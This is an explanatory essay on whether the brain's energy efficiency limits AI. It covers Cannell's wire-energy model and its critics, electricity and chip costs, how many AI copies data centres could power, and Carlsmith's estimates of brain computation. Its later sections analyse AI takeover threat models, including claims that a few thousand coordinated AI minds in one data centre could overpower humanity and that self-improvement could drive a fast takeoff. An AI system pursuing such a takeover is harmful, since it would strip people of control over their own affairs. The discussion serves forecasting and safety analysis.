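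The wire itself needs far less voltage. Its thermal noise is about √(*kTZf*), where *Z* is its impedance (its opposition to a changing current) and *f* is the range of frequencies that matter. At 100 ohms and 3 gigahertz, the noise is about 35 microvolts, so a signal 20 times stronger would be only 0.7 millivolts.

Chips use the transistor's voltage on the wires too, because that is the easy way to build them. The voltage is then about 700 times higher than the wire requires, and the loss is about 500,000 times higher. Byrnes rounds this to six orders of magnitude. (That it resembles Yudkowsky's half a million is an accident, since Yudkowsky's figure describes the brain.)

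To avoid the loss, engineers would need either a tiny voltage converter at each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes believes physics permits both but doubts that either will reach commercial chips soon.

### Why two incompatible models agree

At the voltages chips use, Byrnes's formula gives values similar to the tile model's 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He assumes that a wire's capacitance per metre is about ten times the electric constant (8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre) and that the wire changes voltage for half of the bits it carries.

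| Voltage on the wire | Loss per bit per millimetre, from Byrnes's formula |
|---|---|
| 1 volt | 44 femtojoules |
| 0.5 volts | 11 femtojoules |
| 0.05 volts | 0.11 femtojoules |
| 0.7 millivolts | 0.00002 femtojoules |

Byrnes calls the agreement a coincidence, but a less remarkable one than it looks, because the form of the equations makes similar numbers likely. By his figures, such a wire at 1 volt holds about one extra electron for every 2 nanometres of its length, and moving an electron through 1 volt takes 1 eV. Cannell's model assigns a similar amount, 1 eV per nanometre. In Byrnes's account, however, the spacing of the extra electrons depends on the voltage. If the voltage is ten times lower, they are ten times further apart and each has a tenth of the energy, so the loss per millimetre falls a hundredfold.

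Both models fit today's chips, so we can't use those chips to tell which is right. Byrnes argues directly against the tile model. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. An electrical signal travels over a centimetre in that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. Neighbouring stretches never hold different bits, and no stretch has to erase its old bit to copy the next. The Landauer limit therefore gives no reason to assume a minimum energy use for each nanometre of wire.

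A commenter beneath Byrnes's post traced the tiles to papers by Cavin, Zhirnov and colleagues. These papers describe a hypothetical processor with its switches packed as tightly as physics allows, so that the wires between neighbours are only a few tiles long. The energy per tile accounts for copying one switch's output to about four others. The commenter added that, for long wires, these researchers use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes. If that reading is right, Cannell applied a rule for the shortest wires to wires of every length.

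Cannell replied that he regretted calling his limit "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between size, speed and energy. A designer could save energy with larger signals such as electromagnetic waves, but these take up more space. He also suggested that carbon nanotubes might carry single-electron signals at about 0.1 femtojoules per millimetre, a thousandth of his figure for 1 eV tiles, though much more slowly than copper.

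Evolution and engineers arrived at similar energies per bit with very different materials, which he still sees as evidence of a hard trade-off. Byrnes's account suggests another reason for the similarity. Axons and chip wires both have to charge a capacitance to a voltage high enough to work switches (ion channels or transistors) despite thermal noise. A machine with a different kind of switch would not need to use that much energy.

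### A cable below the claimed minimum

Ege Erdil, another participant in the debate, proposed a more direct test. If a real cable could carry data using much less than 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, the tile model could not describe a general limit on metal wires. Erdil suggested an Ethernet cable carrying 40 gigabits a second over a long distance, but doubted that it would work.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation that a commenter called spxtr did for a different cable. This cable is a rigid coaxial one, with one conductor running inside another, and its specified loss is 10.9 decibels over 100 metres at 5 gigahertz. The calculation has three steps.

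1. Put 1 watt of signal in at one end. By spxtr's figures 0.094 watts come out at the other, and the cable turns the remaining 0.906 watts into heat.
2. Find how much data the surviving signal can carry. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *B* is the bandwidth, *S* the received power and *N* the noise power. With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz and thermal noise of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts, the capacity is about 160 gigabits a second.
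3. Divide the heat by the number of bits and by the length of the cable, 100,000 millimetres. The result is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

That is about 170 times lower than the bottom of Cannell's range. A loss of 10.9 decibels would actually leave 0.081 watts, but correcting this barely changes the result. The tile model still fails under harsher assumptions. A hundred times more noise would raise the energy per bit by less than a third, and a cable that lost 50 decibels would almost double it. A weaker input signal would lower the energy per bit.

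The figure is theoretical. It assumes nearly perfect coding and leaves out the electronics that send and receive the signal. The cable also differs greatly from the thin wires of a chip, where spxtr expected much more noise. The example therefore refutes a universal minimum for sending bits through metal, but it doesn't show that a chip could come close to 0.06 femtojoules. In spxtr's view, the 10 to 100 femtojoules typical of chips result from many engineering constraints rather than a theoretical limit.

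### The prize contest

Much of this argument was a response to a prize. In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who admired Cannell's analysis but felt unable to check it, offered $250 in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He said he would reward whoever advanced the technical debate, without ruling on who was right. DaemonicSigil's post did not impress him at that point, because it seemed to retreat to the weaker claim that exotic reversible computers might beat limits Cannell had set only for ordinary ones.

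More than 100 technical comments followed. In July, Gietelink Oldenziel named Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes the winners and gave each $150. Cannell supplied part of the money. The announcement also highlighted four comments by spxtr, including the cable calculation.

By then Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, described himself in the award post as "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid and wanted the claims spelled out and peer-reviewed, though he still thought many of Cannell's ideas about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible. He called his assessment a layman's, so his change of mind adds little evidence beyond the arguments that led to it.

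### Whether the argument survives for conventional hardware

Cannell's main defence is that his claim covers only conventional hardware. He made this restriction early, rather than adding it later to answer his critics. In an early comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that the brain was already at the limits for "practical irreversible computers".

With the restriction, his claim and Yudkowsky's can both be true. If both are, neurons' distance from the thermodynamic limit would be little evidence of how well evolution had optimised them, since no mechanism available to it could have come much closer. Yudkowsky's inference from wasteful neurons to wasteful mental software would then be much weaker.

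Cannell's inference in the other direction is no stronger. In a comment on DaemonicSigil's post, he argues that evolution must have produced efficient software because it produced efficient hardware over the same period. A commenter replied that people differ much more in cognitive performance than in the energy efficiency of their brains. Efficient hardware can evidently run software of very uneven quality, although Cannell attributes much of the variation in performance to differences in experience.

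The critics concede several points that support his case about near-term chips. DaemonicSigil accepts a figure of about 1 eV per bit for present technology, and Byrnes doesn't expect either optical or superconducting links to remove most of the energy loss inside chips.

Better wires would also save only the energy that wires use. If wiring takes 90% of a machine's energy, as Cannell estimates for the case at issue, perfect wires would make the machine ten times as efficient. If it takes 30–60%, the range given earlier for conventional chips, they would make it 1.4 to 2.5 times as efficient. Byrnes's six orders of magnitude therefore apply only to the wires, unless the switches also improve.

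Cannell makes a similar point by calculating the effect of a millionfold gain in efficiency. A 10-watt brain with that gain would use 10⁻⁵ joules a second to perform the 10¹⁵ synaptic operations he estimates. Each operation would get about 0.06 eV, which is enough to erase three bits but too little for any irreversible machine to multiply 8-bit numbers. He adds that the last millionfold improvement in computers, from Intel's 286 processor to a high-end GPU of 2022, took about 40 years.

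The restriction does less to support Cannell's estimate of how far chips can still improve. If Byrnes is right about wires, the energy they use depends on the voltage, and the match between the tile model and existing chips no longer shows that those chips are near a minimum energy. A conventional chip that ran at half a volt instead of one would lose a quarter as much energy in its wires. The practical limit would then depend mainly on the lowest voltage at which ordinary transistors can work, which Cannell's tile model cannot determine.

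Making the machine smaller is another way to save energy without exotic parts. Cannell thinks heat prevents this, but a commenter on DaemonicSigil's post argued that shrinking might not raise the temperature. If wiring uses nearly all the power, halving every dimension doubles the heat crossing each square centimetre but also halves the distance the heat travels to the surface. These effects cancel, so the centre gets no hotter. Cannell doubted this because a given amount of coolant can carry away only so much heat, and the commenter was not confident that it would work in practice either.

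Critics also asked why the limits of conventional hardware should matter if AI systems can design something better. One argued that an AI slightly more capable than people could do so, and that a single overlooked route to better machines would therefore be enough for a takeoff. Cannell compared his task to showing that an upcoming nuclear test will not ignite the atmosphere, which does not require proof that no future weapon ever could. The restriction to conventional hardware is fair for the scenario he was answering, in which an AI improves itself on existing GPUs. His argument cannot rule out a later takeoff on new hardware, because physics allows machines far more efficient than the brain.

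## The case that efficiency per watt does not limit what AI can do

Byrnes rejected Cannell's model of wires, but he wrote in the discussion of the prize that nothing important about AI seemed to depend on the answer to the efficiency question. Several other critics agree that even if chips never use much less energy than a brain for the same work, this would not hold AI back. The brain had to evolve to be light enough to carry and to run on the food a person could get, but a company can give a machine as much power as it can buy.

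### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce efficient designs even where wasteful ones would work. Human brains would look the way they do even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for AI that transforms the world. An animal with a brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy to run it, and would have trouble moving and being born. Evolution was also testing millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding refinements that kept the brain small took almost no extra search.

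His example is flight. Aeroplanes succeeded without matching birds' ability to fly on very little energy, soar for hours without flapping or take off from rough ground. A sceptic in the late 1800s could have pointed out that nobody knew how to make a machine do these things. Aeroplanes burn much more energy than birds, but they carry far heavier loads at far higher speeds. A commenter beneath *Brain Efficiency* argued that birds do well on miles per calorie, but petroleum is a cheap source of calories and a traveller from New York to London cares about miles per hour.

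Kokotajlo and a research assistant also collected the power-to-weight ratios of early engines. Powered flight arrived at around the time engines matched bird muscle. So a biological benchmark did predict when people would fly, but it was power per kilogram, not energy per mile. For AI, Kokotajlo suggests watching network size and training length. More of the key ingredient also makes design easier. With engines 100 times more powerful for their weight, a very crude craft with a few rotors could fly, although Leonardo's flying machine still could not.

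The engine data are incomplete and cover only one case, and Kokotajlo calls them weak evidence about when AI will arrive. He also objects that anyone arguing from the brain's efficiency has to show that AI needs the same efficiency and that engineers won't soon achieve it. This objection is stronger because it doesn't depend on the engine data. Cannell doesn't try to show either point for the first human-level systems, which he expects to run on GPUs using about a hundred times the brain's power.

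The comparison with aeroplanes works less well for machines that carry their own energy supply. Cannell thinks energy efficiency is extremely important for robots, and partly blames the lack of it for slow progress in robotics. A robot whose onboard AI drew 1 kilowatt would drain a 1 kilowatt-hour battery in an hour, even if it never moved. In Byrnes's scenarios, an AI in a data centre avoids this problem by controlling the robots remotely.

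### What an hour of machine thought costs

In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, Kokotajlo imagined an AI that used 10,000 times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, but was smarter than him in every way and thought 1,000 times as fast. He asked who would care about the energy. The price of electricity indicates roughly how much it would matter.

In August 2026 American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity and commercial customers paid 14.47 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At those prices, an AI that draws 1 kilowatt, fifty times as much as a brain, uses 10 to 14 cents of electricity an hour. Byrnes considered a machine that draws 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much as a brain. Its electricity would cost $1.93 to $2.89 an hour, and cooling might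 add 20–40%. He noted that this was still well below his local minimum wage. An hour's pay at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 would cover an hour of electricity for a machine drawing 50 to 75 kilowatts, or 2,500 to 3,750 times the brain's power.

Kokotajlo's imaginary AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a human and is 10,000 times less energy-efficient, so it would draw 20 watts × 10,000 × 1,000, or 200 megawatts. The electricity would cost $19,000 to $29,000 an hour, or $19 to $29 for each hour's worth of human thinking. That is cheap for thinking better than von Neumann's but too expensive for low-paid work. These figures are consistent with Cannell's reply that an AI can't be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than human workers because it has to compete with them.

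The two ended up disagreeing mostly about wording. Both thought that an AI a billion times less energy-efficient than the brain would be ruled out, since one mind would draw 20 gigawatts, but that one 100 or 1,000 times less efficient would not be. Kokotajlo compared energy to cheese, which would also limit AI if a system consumed enough of it.

Chips cost more than the power they use. Cannell estimated that power and cooling for a copy that draws 1 kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year. Renting the hardware, power included, would cost about $5,000 a year on the cheapest market and at least $20,000 for the GPUs that large companies use. Power and cooling would be 10–40% of the rental cost.

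A more recent project suggests that electricity's share of the cost is near the bottom of that range. Quartz (2026) reports that Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, has about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion. If both figures cover the same sites, the investment is about $57,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years without interest, that is $1.30 an hour per kilowatt, compared with 10 to 14 cents for electricity, so electricity would be 7–10% of the combined cost.

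Byrnes's comparison with the minimum wage looks less favourable to AI once it includes the cost of the chips. At the same rate, a 20-kilowatt machine would cost $26 an hour, excluding electricity. An AI that needs more power usually needs more chips, so an inefficient system can be expensive even where electricity is cheap. Cannell also argues that energy use and other measures of a chip's performance have improved together because both depend on making components smaller.

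AI already does some work for far less than these costs. In *Compute as People*, Casey Milkweed estimates that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, does as much in half an hour as an expert does in an hour. If the chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, that half-hour costs around 70 cents at the Stargate rate. The estimate is informal and covers only tasks that models can already do. The energy that people and AI systems use on the same tasks needs a separate comparison.

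Cannell expects energy to become a larger share of the cost of running AI, because chips may get cheaper to make and will keep their value for longer if hardware progress slows. If the Stargate equipment cost a third as much and lasted three times as long, electricity would rise to 40–50% of the total cost, but that total would be about a fifth of what it is now. Energy would make up more of the owner's costs because AI had become cheaper to run.

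### A machine the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised a different objection in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He wrote that even if Cannell is right about efficiency, a superintelligence could build itself a brain the size of a factory and easily outcompete humanity. He thought 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement were available without packing more computation into the same space, starting by using the output of a single power plant.

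That range is too high for one power plant. A 1-gigawatt plant supplies a hundred million times the power a 10-watt brain uses, or eight orders of magnitude more. Cannell called the claim ridiculous. He said a gigawatt machine would hold about a million GPUs and probably cost over $100 billion, and that Nvidia would first have to grow about tenfold.

The industry overcame those obstacles in about three years. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. A site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

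Training is a harder limit on the size of a single mind. Another commenter assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP and applied a standard scaling rule, under which training data grows in proportion to network size. A network 10,000 times larger would then need 10,000 times as much data and 10⁸ times as much computation, or 10³⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Running together at their full rated speed, about 4 × 10²² FLOP per second, these chips would finish the human-level training run in three days and the larger run in about 800,000 years. If the scaling rule holds that far, a factory is much more likely to house many brain-sized networks than one enormous network.

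Byrnes thinks a fairly small number of those would be enough for an AI takeover. Cannell had estimated that the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2021 matched about 5 million brains in raw computation. But GPUs have much less memory than a brain, which Byrnes thought reduced the figure to about 5,000. He replied that 5,000 was still plenty, since Hitler and Stalin had one brain each. The example leaves out the millions of people who carried out the dictators' orders, but it does show that a mind's influence has little to do with the energy it uses.

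Byrnes added that his argument would work even without chips. Someone who mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with living brains, each too large to fit in a skull and cooled with near-freezing liquid. Cannell answered that such brains would take too long to train. Byrnes agreed that this could rule them out in many scenarios, but not in one where an AI had decades to rebuild industry.

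### Advantages that a watt-for-watt comparison leaves out

Kokotajlo observed that SpaceX's employees use about as much food energy as the same number of 14-year-olds. Cannell correctly replied that the two groups differ mainly in knowledge and training. Machines have an advantage in acquiring both, because every new person has to learn from the beginning, while an AI's developer can copy a trained network onto as many chips as it has.

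Copies can also pool what they learn. Cannell calculates that 1,000 instances of one network, each running at the speed of a brain, could together go through a human lifetime of experience (80 years) in about a month. He also estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on more than 100 human lifetimes' worth of data in about three months, roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could take it in.

Neither example involves a single mind that thinks faster, and by Cannell's estimate more GPUs would not produce one. A million GPUs would run a million instances of 1,000 different networks, all at brain speed. This weakens the argument from clock speed but not the argument from numbers. A large group that shares everything it learns could do much of what one very fast mind could.

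### How many copies power and chips allow

If power is the only limit, the number of copies is the power available divided by the power each copy needs. The table applies this to three of the sites Epoch AI ranks and to all the electricity the EIA expects American power plants to generate in 2026, an average of 518 gigawatts.

| Power supply | Copies at 20 W | Copies at 1 kW | Copies at 20 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
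| Colossus 2 (946 MW) | 47 million | 946,000 | 47,000 |
| New Carlisle (1,037 MW) | 52 million | 1.04 million | 52,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 MW, planned for 2028) | 113 million | 2.3 million | 113,000 |
| All US generation, 2026 (518 GW) | 26 billion | 518 million | 26 million |

Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates for these sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it leaves out the power for cooling. Even so, New Carlisle could run about 50,000 minds at 20 kilowatts each, ten times Byrnes's 5,000. If the hardware were as efficient as a brain, those 5,000 minds would use only 100 kilowatts, and the site could run them in the space of a few server racks.

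In this table, cutting power use from 20 kilowatts per copy to 1 has the same effect on the number of copies as building nineteen more sites the size of New Carlisle. Where an owner can't get more power, efficiency per watt directly determines how many copies can run.

For now, the supply of chips seems to limit AI more than electricity does. Cannell and Byrnes both said so in 2023. At 1 kilowatt each, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 20 gigawatts, or 4% of what American power plants generate. These chips are spread around the world and also do many other kinds of work.

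In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI alone had enough hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the chips now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

The supply of chips is also growing much faster than the supply of power. Epoch AI notes that the number of AI chips can double in a year, unlike a human population, and reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. American electricity demand grew by only 0.2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by 2.1% from 2024 to 2025, according to EUCI, an energy-training company. The EIA forecasts that generation will rise by 56 billion kilowatt-hours in 2027, an average of 6.4 gigawatts. Doubling the 2025 stock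 of chips would take about 20 gigawatts at 1 kilowatt per chip. If all the new chips went to the United States, they would need about three times the forecast increase. More efficient chips would need less, but power could still become the main limit within a few years. Cannell's argument would then apply to the total amount of AI, even if not to the ability of any one system.

### What Cannell concedes

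Cannell agrees with much of this. He wrote that energy is "not by itself an especially taut constraint" on early human-level AI, and he accepts that later systems will surpass people.

But he holds that energy tightly constrains superintelligence. In his view, a system that could clearly overpower humanity would need more intelligence than all of humanity, and therefore a vast amount of computation and energy. He calculated that the world's entire electricity supply, which he put at less than 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million AIs drawing 20 kilowatts each. A commenter who accepted his model concluded that a self-improving AI would stall at about the collective intelligence of human civilization until it could build more power plants. Kokotajlo thought humanity would have lost control long before that point.

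They disagree about how much machine intelligence it would take to overpower humanity, which can't be determined from the brain's efficiency. If Byrnes's 5,000 well-coordinated minds are enough, one existing data centre has enough power to run them, even if each uses 1,000 times as much as a brain. If it takes hundreds of millions, limits on efficiency per watt could delay the outcome by years, unless better software reduces the power each mind needs. Cannell himself told Habryka that once extremely efficient nanotechnology is ruled out, the main question about a fast takeoff is how much software can still improve.

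## How much computation the brain does per joule

Cannell's comparison of brains and chips depends on his estimate that the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic multiplications a second. Other published estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations a second, partly because researchers count different things, from spikes at synapses to interactions between proteins. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviews these estimates and makes several of his own, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts.

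He asks how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. The minimum needed may be lower. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design could use fewer.

He uses four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between the brain's cells.
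- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole.
- The limit method works out how much computation the brain's energy could pay for under Landauer's principle.
- The communication method infers computation from how fast the brain moves information around.

### Spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. Whatever happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out most of the chemistry. For synapses, the calculation is

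synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP per second.

Most estimates give each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in all. Carlsmith assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. A case in the middle is

10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The lowest values give 10¹³ and the highest give 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, which is lower than many authors assume. Recordings tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire. Carlsmith relies more on evidence about the brain's energy use. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a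 spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Quanta Magazine reports a rate of four a second, which would raise Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation by a factor of 4 to 40. He considers 10 a second possible but unlikely.

One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which Sarpeshkar estimated in 2010 would take 40 FLOP.

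These operations can be imprecise. Carlsmith cites estimates that a synapse stores between a quarter of a bit and about 5 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. The same evidence bears on Cannell's minimum energy for a synapse, because Cannell also assumes 8 bits.

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. The simplest rule from artificial neural networks, applied 100 times a second, takes about 10¹³ FLOP per second for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than it needs to be to reproduce the brain's abilities.

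He expects learning to fit within the same range, since the usual way of training artificial networks only about doubles the computation at each step. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, to add little computation, because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes.

The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ depends heavily on the choice to count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second even at one FLOP per update.

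### What dendrites might add

Dendrites may process signals as well as carry them to the cell body. They can produce their own spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread out. Carlsmith says dendritic processing is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

The evidence for a high estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith estimates takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. Running one such network for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

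That figure is probably far too high as a measure of what neurons contribute to thought. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work. They were also predicting individual spikes and voltages to the millisecond, which may be more precise than the brain's work requires. And a system that is hard to predict need not be a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Finally, if each operation in that figure erased eight bits, even an ideal irreversible machine at body temperature would need nearly 50 watts, more than the brain uses.

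An argument from the shape of dendrites, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggests a much lower FLOP count. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and checking whether the sum is enough to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each of which transforms its own subtotal before passing it on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these transformations than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

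The argument works best for a model that updates every input at every step. If the model updates synapses only when spikes arrive but must recompute every branch each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches could require 100 or 1,000 times as much computation.

Evolution may have favoured complicated dendrites because they save energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) proposes that artificial networks with active dendrites could spend much less energy on communication. If real dendrites save energy in a similar way, a neuron may do more computing for each spike it sends than the simplest models assume. This makes the upper part of Carlsmith's range somewhat more plausible, but we can't infer how many FLOP a dendrite is worth from an energy saving.

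### Estimates from the eye, from physics and from communication

The functional method's results vary widely with how one describes the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec assumed that it detects edges and motion. He multiplied a million output fibres by 100 calculations per detection and ten detections a second to get 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would do 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

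But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes take about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, depending on the basis for scaling. Energy use is the natural basis for a question about efficiency. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina, so scaling by energy gives 4 × 10¹² from Moravec's figure and 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ from the networks.

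Carlsmith's summary of his own report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also scales up from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle case, a classifier that fully matched a person would need 100 times as much, and the brain would devote 0.01–0.1% of its capacity to the task, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls his values for these two assumptions "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

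The limit method sets a ceiling of about 10²¹ FLOP per second if each FLOP erases eight bits, or 10¹⁹ if each erases as many bits as it does in present-day digital multipliers, since 20 watts could power 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. The true figure could be higher, because the brain need not erase a bit for every operation that a computer would use to imitate it.

Carlsmith reports two attempts at the communication method but has not checked them. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100, an Nvidia GPU that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the brain might compute no more than the GPU does. AI Impacts, a research group, counted each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, a measure also used for supercomputers. It estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight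 leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP for each step. At the same ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Dividing each estimate by 20 watts gives FLOP per joule:

| Method | FLOP per second | FLOP per joule at 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹³ |
| Functional, networks that predict retinal spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁸ |
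| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Limit (a ceiling) | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Communication, Christiano | up to 10¹⁴ | up to 5 × 10¹² |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, which is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. He puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second at under 10%. He finds the arguments for a smaller requirement stronger than those for a larger one, but warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

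### What the range does to claims about parity

Cannell's estimate lies near the middle of the mechanistic range. The table uses his figures for chips (a 300-watt GPU in 2021 and a further gain of 10 to 100 times) and varies only the brain's throughput. It sets the GPU's throughput at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the upper end of his estimate for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP per second | 2021 GPU compared with a 20-watt brain | Best conventional chip compared with the brain |
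|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 times as efficient | 70 to 700 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 times less efficient | from two-thirds as efficient to 7 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,500 times less efficient | 15 to 150 times less efficient |

If the first row is right, chips passed the brain's efficiency years ago and can still improve a lot. If the last row is right, conventional chips will never match the brain per watt. Cannell's conclusion that chips will reach about the brain's efficiency and then stall holds only for rows near the middle of the table.

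The uncertainty matters just as much for predicting when chips will reach parity. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so if efficiency doubled every two years, the two ends of the range would put parity about 27 years apart. Predicting parity to within a few years therefore requires a more precise estimate of the brain's operations than neuroscientists can yet make.

### Where the energy goes

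Neuroscientists know much more about the brain's energy use than about how many FLOP it performs. In 2001 Attwell and Laughlin drew up an energy budget for the rat cortex. They estimated how many ATP molecules each process in a neuron consumes, then multiplied by how often the process occurs when neurons average four spikes a second. *Synapses*, a review, reports that 47% of the energy in their budget goes to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes set off in receiving neurons, 13% to maintaining resting voltages, and 6% to recycling neurotransmitter and moving calcium.

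Later work reversed the order of the two largest items in the energy budget, putting currents in the receiving neurons ahead of spikes. Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate of the energy a spike uses on the giant axon of the squid. In that axon, the channels that let sodium in and those that let potassium out are open together for longer than in mammals, which wastes energy. Measurements in mammals show that the sodium entering during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* says the early calculations also underestimated the energy synapses use, probably because they assumed too low a chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter. In a revised budget by Harris and colleagues, summarised in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, spikes take 22% of the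 energy, resting voltages 20% and currents in the receiving neurons about 50%.

These revisions also affect Carlsmith's estimate, because his low firing rate depends on Lennie's energy calculation. *Constancy and trade-offs* lists Lennie's work among the studies that assumed too little neurotransmitter release. Neurons could fire more often on the same energy if each spike used less of it, but higher energy use at synapses would lower the rate, so the net effect on the estimate of 0.16 spikes a second is unclear.

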